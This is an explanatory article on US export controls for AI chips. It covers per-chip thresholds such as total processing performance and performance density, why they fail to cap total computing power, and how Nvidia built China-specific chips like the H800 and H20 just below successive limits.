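# AI chips just below export-control limits, and why hardware thresholds struggle to control computing power

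## Why a limit on each chip does not limit total computing power

Export controls on AI chips are government rules that keep certain processors out of certain countries or make them harder to buy there. The United States has the most extensive set, which dates from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. BIS has revised the rules several times since, most recently in November 2026. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters in October 2023 that the first major revision aimed to "control access to computing power", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. The main test in the rules, however, covers only the performance of a single chip. A chip at or above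 a stated level, the control threshold, needs government permission to be exported to China, while a chip below it is easier to buy. Many of the problems with hardware thresholds arise because AI developers use many chips together.

### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to carry out thousands of multiplications and additions at once. This suits neural networks, whose work is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs began as chips for drawing video-game images, and gaming chips and AI chips are still closely related, which has complicated the export rules from the start.

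Developers use accelerators to train AI models and then to run them. In training, software feeds a model enormous amounts of data, repeatedly measuring its errors and adjusting billions of internal numbers to reduce them. Running the trained model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, but a service with millions of users needs a great many answers.

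Training depends on arithmetic speed and fast links to other chips, while inference, such as generating text, depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its own memory, so a chip can be mediocre at one and excellent at the other. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, ran inference 20% faster than the H100, which US rules barred from China. It also argued that inference has become central to training and improving models, so a rule written with training in mind can leave out much of the relevant computing power.

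Training a large model on one chip would take too long. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run needs 10^25 operations and the chip sustains 40% of its peak speed, one H100 would need about 800 years. Ten thousand H100s, each running at that rate, would finish in 29 days. A large model also does not fit in a single chip's memory. Developers therefore build clusters, in which many accelerators each take a share of the work and exchange results over a fast network. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 revision of the rules, similarly described supercomputers as thousands of processing cores in one location joined by a high-speed connection.

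### How US export licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the Commerce Control List, which covers the goods, software and technology subject to its licensing authority (*Part 738*). The entry for AI chips, coded ECCN 3A090, defines them chiefly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak speed, and by performance density, which is TPP relative to chip area.

Shipping a listed item to certain destinations or buyers is not banned, but it requires a license, which is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for the transaction. Some listed items qualify for a license exception, which BIS's *Part 740* defines as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise require a license.

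When an exporter has to apply for a license, the review policy can matter as much as the threshold. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while case-by-case review has no default answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) left the control list unchanged but moved Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau, subject to conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described the change as replacing strict exclusion with "managed access".

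BIS also sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries of concern for national security and missile technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University analyzed how the October 2023 rule affected particular buyers. The table compares its findings for the H100 and the RTX 4090, a high-end Nvidia gaming chip.

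| Buyer | H100 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Company in China | License, likely denied | Advance notice to BIS |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia or Vietnam | License, likely denied | No license |
| French company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia | License, likely approved | No license |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | License, case by case | No license |

BIS has since changed some of these outcomes, but an exporter still has to answer the same kind of question: which chip, which country and whose company. The number of chips does not affect whether a chip is on the list.

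### A limit on the chip and a limit on the total

In a hypothetical case, a government wants to keep a buyer from assembling a million units of computing power. It requires a license for any chip rated at 100 units or more, and it refuses those licenses. The buyer would have needed 5,000 of the best chips on the market, which are rated at 200. Instead, it orders 10,102 chips rated at 99, none of which needs a license. If officials then halve the limit to 50, a manufacturer can bring out a chip rated at 49, and the buyer can reach the same total with 20,409 of them.

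Total computing power is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. The rule limits the performance of each chip but not the number of chips, so no limit above zero caps the total.

The limit does make computing power more expensive. If the 99-unit chip in the example costs 70% as much as the 200-unit chip, the buyer pays about 41% more for the same million units. The buyer also needs more electricity, more floor space and a bigger network, and large clusters lose some time to communication. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told VOA (2023) three months before the October revision that buyers can put more of the weaker chips together, at greater expense and with more energy, and that "the Chinese are happy to do that." A per-chip threshold therefore works more like a tax than a cap. How much it restricts a buyer depends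 on how good the permitted chips are and on the buyer's money, power and chip supply.

In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it was adding performance density to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together match restricted ones. The new test caught small, advanced chips that the old one had missed, but it is still a test of each chip. The rule does combine chips to a limited extent, because exporters must calculate performance at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board, as CSET explained. Four small chips on one board therefore count as one item, while the same four on separate boards count as four, even if network cables connect them.

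Since 2022, US rules have also limited total computing power through a control on supercomputers. It applies to systems that can reach 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. One company objected that a Chinese operator could buy a smaller system and later quietly upgrade it past the limit with parts from someone else. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in its 2023 rule that the control depends on what exporters know, and that it did not expect them to collect statements from every computer user in China. The exchange helps explain why regulators like per-chip limits, since an exporter can check a chip against its specifications, while applying a limit on the total requires knowing what else the buyer owns.

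Licensing can add a limit on quantity. Under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires applicants to certify that shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what they ship for use in the United States. This cap depends on US sales rather than on any Chinese buyer's total, and it applies only to chips that need a license. Other approaches measure total computing power directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, would cover any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, whatever chips it contained. BIS's rule of November 2026 limits the combined computing power of the chips in some data centers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

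Sources disagree about how much the gap matters in practice. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls assume that someone can stop restricted parties from aggregating lower-performance chips, but they provide no means of doing so. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more favorable, arguing that the October 2023 definition appears to have covered the relevant chips because widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. This argument has some merit, since buyers have little reason to risk smuggling if a legal chip serves them equally well. However, smuggling shows only that restricted chips were better for some purpose, and the H20's speed at inference suggests that they were not better for every purpose.

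### Two meanings of "gray zone"

The phrase entered the chip-control debate in October 2023, when officials briefed reporters on the revised rule. One official said the best chips suited AI most, but a buyer with enough money could make do with somewhat weaker ones after "a little jury-rigging" (Bloomberg report carried by Stars and Stripes, 2023). The government wanted to watch that gray-zone activity without banning it: "We want to be able to monitor movements of chips in that area," an official said in Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023).

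In its narrower sense, the gray zone is a legal category of chips that are on the control list but that exporters can sell under a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). For China, using the exception involves notifying BIS before the sale. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, used the phrase this way for data-center chips listed under paragraph b of ECCN 3A090, which are just below the strictest limits. The exception also covers the most powerful gaming chips. The RTX 4090 falls under it because it is designed for gaming, even though its raw performance exceeds the main threshold.

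Other writers have used the phrase for chips that fall entirely outside the technical limits. In CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, Emily Benson applied it to chips outside the threshold that nevertheless "contravene the original intention of the rule", and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) repeated the wording. Benson's main examples, Nvidia's A800 and H800, fit this use poorly, because officials said that the new limits restricted both outright. The later H20, L20 and L2 fit better. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) lists them as the best GPUs that Nvidia could export under the 2025 version of the rules.

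The two meanings cover chips that export rules treat differently. When a listed chip goes to China under the exception, BIS learns of the sale beforehand and can object. For a chip that is off the list, 3A090 gives BIS neither notice nor a veto, although other rules, such as those on blacklisted companies, may still apply. It is clearer to keep "gray-zone chip" for the listed kind and use "sub-threshold chip" for any chip below a limit that the writer specifies.

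### Why regulators leave room below the limit

Although weaker chips add up, governments do not set the threshold very low, partly because performance alone is a poor guide to a chip's use. CSET reasoned that BIS probably wanted to cut the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600, but that the lower limit alone would have caught consumer gaming chips and discontinued data-center chips that nobody meant to control. Ordinary chips also get faster every year, so a fixed limit would gradually cover more of the consumer market. BIS therefore exempted chips below 4,800 that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centers.

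Broad rules also burden ordinary business. One company told BIS that the 2022 controls affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items, and that each needed some analysis or marking. Another warned that smaller firms would "over-comply" and refuse legitimate sales. According to Axios, Raimondo said that the controls were "not designed to impair China's economic growth" and that the vast majority of semiconductors would remain unrestricted.

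Export controls also affect chipmakers' revenue. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in November 2023 that about a quarter of the company's data-center revenue came from countries under export controls, according to Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*. Atkinson argued to Export Compliance Daily that losing those sales would shrink the profits that pay for the next generation of chips and would push China to develop its own. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that overly broad controls would encourage foreign customers to look elsewhere. Both had an interest in the outcome, since Atkinson's foundation has long advocated for the technology industry and the association represents chipmakers, but the argument has carried weight in Washington under two administrations. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review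 for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quoted a 2026 statement in which supporters of H200 sales said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Exempting gaming chips is also risky. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that if developers could pool consumer GPUs for a training run, as cryptocurrency miners have pooled their machines, any scheme that monitors only data-center chips would have a serious gap. It adds that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large-scale attempt. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* judges an extreme version, training a leading model across a large number of home computers, unlikely ever to be feasible. Thousands of gaming chips installed in one building are a more practical worry. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in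 *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it wanted notice of sales of a small number of high-end gaming chips so that it could see where they went and prevent their misuse.

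## Choosing what to measure on a chip

A limit on each chip needs a measure that exporters can calculate for any product, from a gaming card to a custom AI processor. Regulators can measure how fast a chip does arithmetic, reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips, and designers can change each speed more or less separately. US rules have relied mainly on arithmetic speed since October 2022, but BIS has changed what it measures alongside it, and Nvidia has designed chips to fit each version of the rules.

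### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines total processing performance with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

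An H100 can do at most 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. Nvidia's data sheets list 989 trillion operations a second because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989 × 16, with no further doubling.

Sparsity can cause the same mistake. If a developer sets half the numbers in a model to zero in a regular pattern, recent Nvidia chips can skip multiplying by those zeros and run up to twice as fast. Sales material often quotes the faster rate, which for the H100 is 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The rule counts only dense arithmetic, in which the chip skips nothing.

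The formula includes bit length because most AI chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by bit length puts both on one scale. The H100's dense 8-bit rate is about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same TPP as the calculation using its 16-bit rate. If the results differ, the highest counts. The rule's main limit, a TPP of 4,800, corresponds to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones.

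The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote this formula after companies complained about the 2022 version, which multiplied bit length by trillions of operations without defining an operation. The 2022 version used the bit length of the longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so a literal reading could have given a chip twice its intended rating. BIS considered publishing a guide to the old calculation but simplified the text instead.

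TPP identifies fast chips of any type from any manufacturer, and an exporter can calculate it in a minute from a brochure. But it measures theoretical peak performance, and real chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The formula leaves out memory and links to other chips. It also counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, even though a model that works well with 4-bit numbers gets as much out of each operation.

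A manufacturer can lower a chip's TPP without redesigning it by switching off some of the arithmetic units or running them more slowly, leaving the rest of the chip unchanged. CSET noted that manufacturers often cut a chip's performance during testing and packaging anyway, so the bare silicon can have a higher TPP than the finished product.

### The 2022 test and interconnect bandwidth

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed a chip under 3A090 only if its processing performance reached 4,800 on the older version of the TPP scale and it could exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

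The second condition measured interconnect bandwidth. It covered products built for large clusters and excluded gaming cards, which have no comparable link. The weakness was that a chip had to meet both conditions, so one with a link of 599 gigabytes a second stayed off the list no matter how fast its arithmetic was.

Nvidia's H800, sold in China until the 2023 revision, stayed within the 2022 limits by keeping the H100's peak AI arithmetic speed but cutting the link between chips from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips the 2022 limits allowed could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. That is plausible, because a slower link slows training only when chips have to wait for each other, and developers can schedule much of the data exchange while the chips are calculating. Lowering the link limit from 600 gigabytes a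 second to, say, 300 would have covered the H800, but a manufacturer could have cut the link speed again.

BIS dropped the interconnect condition from 3A090 in October 2023. In one of the rule's replies to public comments, BIS says it kept the parameter, but the new text of 3A090 has no such condition. A broader entry with lighter controls, 3A991.p, still has a transfer-rate test, which covers chips that reach 150 gigabytes a second.

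### Performance density and the 2023 test

Dropping the interconnect condition dealt with the H800 but not with small chips. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip before the H100, has a TPP of 4,992. If a manufacturer divided the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the limit, and a buyer could combine them in a cluster.

The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimeters. (A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits.) Dividing a chip into three cuts its TPP and area in the same proportion, so each third of an A100 would have the same density as the whole chip, 6.04. The rule covers data-center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more, so it would cover the thirds but not quarters, whose TPP would be 1,248.

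The table gives the October 2023 limits, branch by branch. BIS made corrections to the rule in April 2024.

| Branch | TPP | Performance density | Data-center chip bound for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 | Advance notice (NAC) |
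| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 | Advance notice (NAC) |

A chip is on the list if it meets any one branch. Some chips, such as one with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 4, meet a branch in each paragraph, and the stricter paragraph a then applies.

Density separates two Nvidia data-center chips with similar TPPs. The L4, a small card, has a TPP of about 1,936, an eighth of the H100's, but its die measures only about 294 square millimeters. That gives it a density of 6.6, which puts it under a.2. The V100, from 2017, has a slightly higher TPP of 2,000, but its older silicon covers 815 square millimeters, so its density is 2.5 and it meets none of the branches. This is roughly the outcome BIS wanted, because density is a proxy for how modern a chip is, and a modern chip does more work for the same electricity.

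The applicable die area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Manufacturers generally use these transistors in processes of 16 nanometers and below. Without this condition, a manufacturer could lower a chip's density by attaching a large, cheap die from an old production line. According to CSET, Assistant Secretary of Commerce Thea Rozman Kendler clarified in November 2023 that the area includes caches, the small, fast memories on the logic die, but not separate memory stacks packaged beside it.

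A larger die still lowers the density if it comes from a modern process. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,350 has a density of 5.9 on a 400-square-millimeter die, so b.2 applies. On a 750-square-millimeter die, the density is 3.1, and the chip is off the list without any loss of speed. Each chip costs more to make, because a wafer yields about half as many. The manufacturer can recover some of that cost by filling the extra area with cache, which makes the chip faster at some tasks. The definition also counts the area of circuits that the manufacturer has switched off.

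Together, the limits set a maximum TPP for an unlisted data-center chip of any given size. A chip of up to 500 square millimeters must stay below 1,600. The maximum then rises with area to 2,400 at 750 square millimeters and stays there up to 1,500. It rises again beyond that, but a chip would need 3,000 square millimeters of modern silicon to get close to 4,800. Chipmakers cannot print a single die much larger than about 850 square millimeters, so such a chip would need at least four large dies in one package and would still provide less arithmetic than one A100. The density limits are therefore hard to evade at the top of the range, and it is easier to stay within them with a single large die just below 2,400 or a small one just below 1,600.

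### Four chips under both tests

The table applies both tests to four Nvidia products, using the company's published speeds for dense 8-bit arithmetic.

| | A100 | H800 | H20 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 624 | 1,979 | 296 | 661 |
| TPP | 4,992 | about 15,824 | 2,368 | about 5,285 |
| Die area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 814 | 609 |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 19.4 | 2.91 | 8.7 |
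| Main link to other chips (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 64 |
| October 2022 test | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| October 2023 test | a.1 and a.2 | a.1 and a.2 | Not listed | a.1, eligible for NAC |

The A100 narrowly meets both parts of the 2022 test. Its TPP is 4% above the limit, and its link alone reaches the required 600. Under the 2023 test, its TPP is enough to meet a.1, and its density of 6.04 also satisfies a.2. Regulators probably set the limits this close to the A100's specifications on purpose. A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 and a die of 811 square millimeters has a density of 5.92, so the density limit matches a chip slightly smaller and slower than the A100.

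The H800's arithmetic performance is more than three times the 2022 limit. Its main link provides 400 gigabytes a second and its ordinary server connection adds 128, for a total of 528, which was low enough to keep it off the list until BIS removed the interconnect condition. Under the 2023 test, its TPP is high enough to meet a.1, and its density is more than three times the a.2 limit.

The H20, which Nvidia designed after the 2023 revision, reverses the compromise. It keeps the H100's 900-gigabyte link and gives up 85% of its arithmetic. Nvidia built it on the H100's die design with much of the arithmetic turned off, which lowered the density from 19.4 to 2.91 with no change in area. Its distance from the limits differs a great deal from branch to branch:

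- For a.1, it has 49% of the required TPP.
- For a.2, it has enough TPP but 49% of the required density.
- For b.1, it has enough density, and its TPP of 2,368 is 32 short of 2,400, a gap of 1.3%.
- For b.2, it has enough TPP, and its density of 2.91 is 9% short of 3.2.

If Nvidia had rated the H20 at 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second instead of 296, the chip would have been listed under b.1. With the same rating but a die smaller than 740 square millimeters, it would have reached a density of 3.2 and been listed under b.2.

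The RTX 4090 has a higher TPP and density than the A100, but the 2022 test did not cover it because it has no fast link. It meets a.1 in the 2023 test but remains eligible for NAC because it is a gaming card.

### "Designed or marketed" for data centers

With the interconnect condition gone, the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on an exemption to keep most gaming cards off the list. The exemption covers chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800, whatever their density.

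The criterion changes the outcome for many chips. Nvidia's RTX 4080, another gaming card, has a TPP of about 3,119 and a density of about 8.2. A data-center chip with those figures would fall under a.2 and need a license, but the RTX 4080 is not on the list. Nvidia also uses the RTX 4090's die design in the L40S, which it sells for data centers. Both cards have a TPP above 4,800, but only the RTX 4090 qualifies for the exception.

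According to CSET, officials and lawyers judge a product by its features, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection, and by what the manufacturer publishes about it. These are reasonable signs of a chip's purpose, since gaming cards have less memory than data-center chips and slow links to one another, which makes them awkward for training large models. But the criterion depends on the manufacturer's intentions, which the buyer may not share. Even if a manufacturer leaves off the socket and advertises to gamers or engineers, a buyer can fill a server with the cards. BIS evidently saw room for improvement, because in the same rule it asked the public how to refine the parameters for non-data-center chips.

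Most of this information comes from the company that designed the chip. That is a problem when a Chinese firm designs a chip and pays a foreign factory to make it, because the factory works from design files, not published specifications. CSET noted that factories lacked the technology to screen these files for TPP and density and relied mainly on what customers told them. BIS therefore added a simpler warning sign in 2023. Factories must investigate further if a product will contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The A100, with 54 billion transistors, would require this investigation.

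The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which in effect shifted the burden of proof where nobody can measure TPP reliably. Morrison Foerster explained that factories must now presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centers, unless the designer is on an approved or authorized list or the factory can show otherwise. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, leaves designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

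### Memory bandwidth, memory size and inference

Paragraphs 3A090.a and 3A090.b do not take a processor's memory into account, although memory largely determines how fast a chip generates text. An H20 would have the same TPP and density with half its memory or twice as much. Another paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory as a separate product.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read nearly all of the model's internal numbers, called weights, from memory. (Some models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the reading and the arithmetic together.) A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token requires about two operations per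 weight, or 140 billion in all, which the H20 can do in about half a millisecond at peak speed.

The H100 does the same arithmetic in less than a tenth of a millisecond. But it reads memory at 3,350 gigabytes a second, so each pass takes 20.9 milliseconds. The chip with 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed produces tokens about 19% faster, close to the 20% advantage the Institute for Progress calculated.

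The H20's lead shrinks as the number of users grows, because a chip can read the weights once for many conversations but must do separate arithmetic for each. In this example, the H20's arithmetic takes as long as its reading at about 37 simultaneous conversations, and the H100 moves ahead at about 44. However, the chip must also keep a separate record of each conversation in memory and reread it for every token, which favors the H20's faster memory. The H20 also has more room for these records. Loading the model leaves 26 of its 96 gigabytes free, compared with 10 of the H100's 80.

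When a model reads a user's prompt, the chip can process all the tokens together, which it can't do when the model writes. A prompt of 2,000 tokens needs about 280 trillion operations. At peak speed, these take the H20 nearly a second and the H100 about a seventh of a second. Training is more like reading than writing, since the model processes large amounts of existing text at once.

A limit on memory bandwidth would catch chips like the H20, and BIS has since adopted one, but only as a condition for case-by-case review of exports to China. Under the January 2026 licensing policy, a chip's total DRAM bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second to qualify, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. DRAM is ordinary working memory, including the high-bandwidth stacks beside an AI processor. A DRAM limit would miss some inference chips, which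 keep a model's weights mainly in memory on the logic die. For other chips, a manufacturer can comply by fitting fewer or slower stacks. Buyers can combine the bandwidth of several chips, much as they combine computing power, by splitting a model so that each chip reads only its own share.

Memory size is the easiest measure to check, and probably the weakest on its own. A size limit would cover chips that can hold a large model on their own, but it would have to count only fast memory, because ordinary servers also carry hundreds of gigabytes of memory that is too slow for running such models. A manufacturer can get below the limit by leaving out a stack of memory, and developers can shrink the model. Stored at 4 bits per weight instead of 8, the 70-gigabyte model in the example takes up 35 gigabytes, so a chip with half the memory can run it, usually with some loss of quality.

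## Setting the limit and what manufacturers build beneath it

After choosing what to measure, regulators have to set a limit, and chipmakers then know how good a chip can be before its export needs permission. Nvidia has responded quickly to new limits. It announced a compliant data-center chip about a month after the October 2022 rule and was shipping new compliant chips about four months after the October 2023 rule.

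### Where to draw the line

The 2023 limits combine TPP with performance density and treat gaming cards separately. To show the basic choice more clearly, the table applies three possible limits on TPP alone to real chips, using published speeds. The figures for the Google and AMD chips and the L40 are from the Rhodium Group.

| Limit on TPP | Chips the limit would cover | Best-known chips just below it |
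|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | H100 (15,824), AMD MI250 (5,792), A100 (4,992) | Google TPU v4 (4,400), RTX 4080 (3,119), L40 (2,896) |
| 2,400 | All of the above | H20 (2,368), V100 (2,000) |
| 1,600 | All of the above, plus Google TPU v3 (1,968), L4 (1,936), RTX 4070 (1,864) | L2 (1,544) |

A limit of 4,800 stops the A100 but allows a chip as fast as the TPU v4. Google used about 6,000 TPU v4 chips in 2022 to train PaLM, one of the largest language models of its time. A limit of 1,600 covers nearly everything useful for large-scale AI, but also old chips such as the V100 and ordinary gaming cards such as the RTX 4070, which sold for $599.

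A low limit also reduces exporters' sales. China's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue fell from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage within months of the October 2023 rule, according to Fortune (2024). Nvidia could afford the loss because customers elsewhere were buying so much, but the same loss would do more harm to a chipmaker with weaker demand at home.

Competition from Chinese chipmakers limits how low a regulator can usefully set the threshold. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer Wars*, pointed out that Huawei's Ascend 910, a Chinese AI chip from 2019, already exceeded the new US limits, so its successor would beat anything Nvidia could legally sell there. If Chinese factories can make enough of a chip, barring its American equivalent costs US firms revenue without reducing China's computing power much. Production volume matters a great deal because a good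 Chinese design is of little use to buyers who can't get the chip.

Any sharp limit also gives designers a target. A buyer would hardly notice the difference between a chip with a TPP of 4,799 and one with 4,801, but the second needs a license that BIS will probably refuse. A manufacturer's likely revenue from China therefore rises with performance up to the limit and then drops to almost nothing. The most profitable design for that market is the most powerful chip below the limit, and that remains true if the limit is lowered.

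The notice requirement for gray-zone chips made the cutoff less abrupt in 2023. But as the Rhodium Group observed, a company selling such chips had to allow for BIS watching how the industry adapted and then changing the thresholds. Nvidia designed its next data-center chips for China to fall below the gray zone too, so in practice the lower limit of the notice requirement became the design target.

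### The products, rule by rule

The table lists Nvidia's main China-specific products and the chips it derived them from. The last column compares each product with the nearest limit, again using published speeds.

| Product (derived from) | First public | What Nvidia reduced | What it left intact | Distance below the nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (A100) | November 2022 | Main link between chips, from 600 GB/s to 400 | Arithmetic, memory | 23% (total link speed) |
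| H800 (H100) | March 2023 | Main link between chips, from 900 GB/s to 400 | AI arithmetic, memory | 12% (total link speed) |
| H20 (H100) | November 2023 | Arithmetic, by 85% | Main link; memory became larger and faster | 1% (TPP) |
| L20 (L40) | November 2023 | Arithmetic, by 34% | Memory | 2% (density) |
| L2 (L4) | November 2023 | Arithmetic, by 20% | Memory | 4% (TPP) |
| RTX 4090 D (RTX 4090) | December 2023 | Arithmetic, by 11% | Memory | 2% (TPP) |
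| RTX 5090 D (RTX 5090) | January 2025 | AI arithmetic, by 29% | Graphics cores, memory | 1% (TPP) |
| RTX 5090 D V2 (RTX 5090 D) | August 2025 | Memory size and bandwidth, by 25% | Arithmetic | 4% (memory bandwidth) |

Designing a new chip takes years, but Nvidia made most of its chips below the limit by disabling or slowing parts of an existing one, which takes months at most. It also had early warning of the rule that BIS published on October 7, 2022. In late August, officials told Nvidia by letter that the A100, the H100 and future chips matching the A100 in both speed and links would need licenses. Nvidia later said the A800 went into production in the third quarter, so work on it began before the rule was published.

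The first two chips, the A800 and H800, were close substitutes for the originals. Patel and colleagues estimated that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China by October 2023. Intel took a similar approach with a cut-down version of its Gaudi2 processor.

BIS announced the second rule on October 17, 2023, and brought forward the start date for the most powerful chips to October 23. Nvidia told investors that the rule covered the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. These were most of the Nvidia products a Chinese AI company would have wanted. The rule also covered the small L4, which Patel and colleagues considered well below the level that even advocates of strict controls wanted to restrict.

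Patel and colleagues also forecast that Nvidia would be unable to design another chip for China, arguing that the density limit would force it back to roughly the performance of the V100 and that adding blank silicon would not help. Within about three weeks, specifications of the H20, L20 and L2 were circulating. Fortune (2023) reported on November 21 that Nvidia was working on new chips that would not trigger the restrictions. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported that by February 2024 the company had begun shipping products to China that needed no license.

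The forecast was nearly right about arithmetic. The H20's TPP is only 18% higher than the V100's, and its density is 19% higher. But Patel and colleagues also concluded that large language models could not run efficiently on any chip that met the limits. The H20 reads its memory more than four times as fast as the V100, which matters more for generating text than its slow arithmetic does.

Nvidia did much the same with its gaming cards. It introduced the RTX 4090 D ten weeks after the October 2023 rule and said it was about 5% slower than the original in demanding games. For the RTX 5090 D, it left the graphics cores alone and reduced only the AI arithmetic, so gamers lost almost nothing. BIS presumably wanted the gaming exemption to produce cards that are fully useful for games and less useful for AI, and this is about as close as a manufacturer has come. But the 5090 D still has 32 gigabytes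 of fast memory and a TPP of about 4,750, twice the H20's, so a server full of them is still useful for AI models that fit in the memory.

### The H20 needs a license, 2025

Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a license for more than a year. Nvidia (2025) reported that the US government told the company on April 9, 2025, that the chip now needed one. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Officials said they were concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. They imposed the requirement through letters to individual companies without changing the limits in 3A090, so a chip could meet every published condition for unlicensed sale and still need a license.

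Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended on April 27 for unsold H20 chips and supplies it had promised to buy. H20 sales that quarter were $4.6 billion, about 12% of its data-center revenue, and nearly all of them must have come before the letter. Products designed for one country's rules are hard to sell elsewhere, because customers who can buy an H100 or something newer have little reason to want an H20. Nvidia did sell some of the leftover chips outside China in the following quarter.

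The letters also affected gaming cards. Intel told Chinese customers that the new requirement began at a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second, and the RTX 5090 D has a bandwidth of 1,792. That August, Nvidia released the RTX 5090 D V2, which has 24 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,344. In a Russian review of the card, *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, Воробьев (2026) found that it was about 5% slower than the unrestricted RTX 5090 in high-resolution games, and that the restrictions were noticeable mainly in work with current AI models.

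The administration changed course in July 2025, three months after the letters. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, attributed the reversal to intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. AMD was cleared at the same time to resume sales of the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision on television, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack." That aim differs from the purpose of the 2023 rule, and a popular chip just under the limit helps achieve it.

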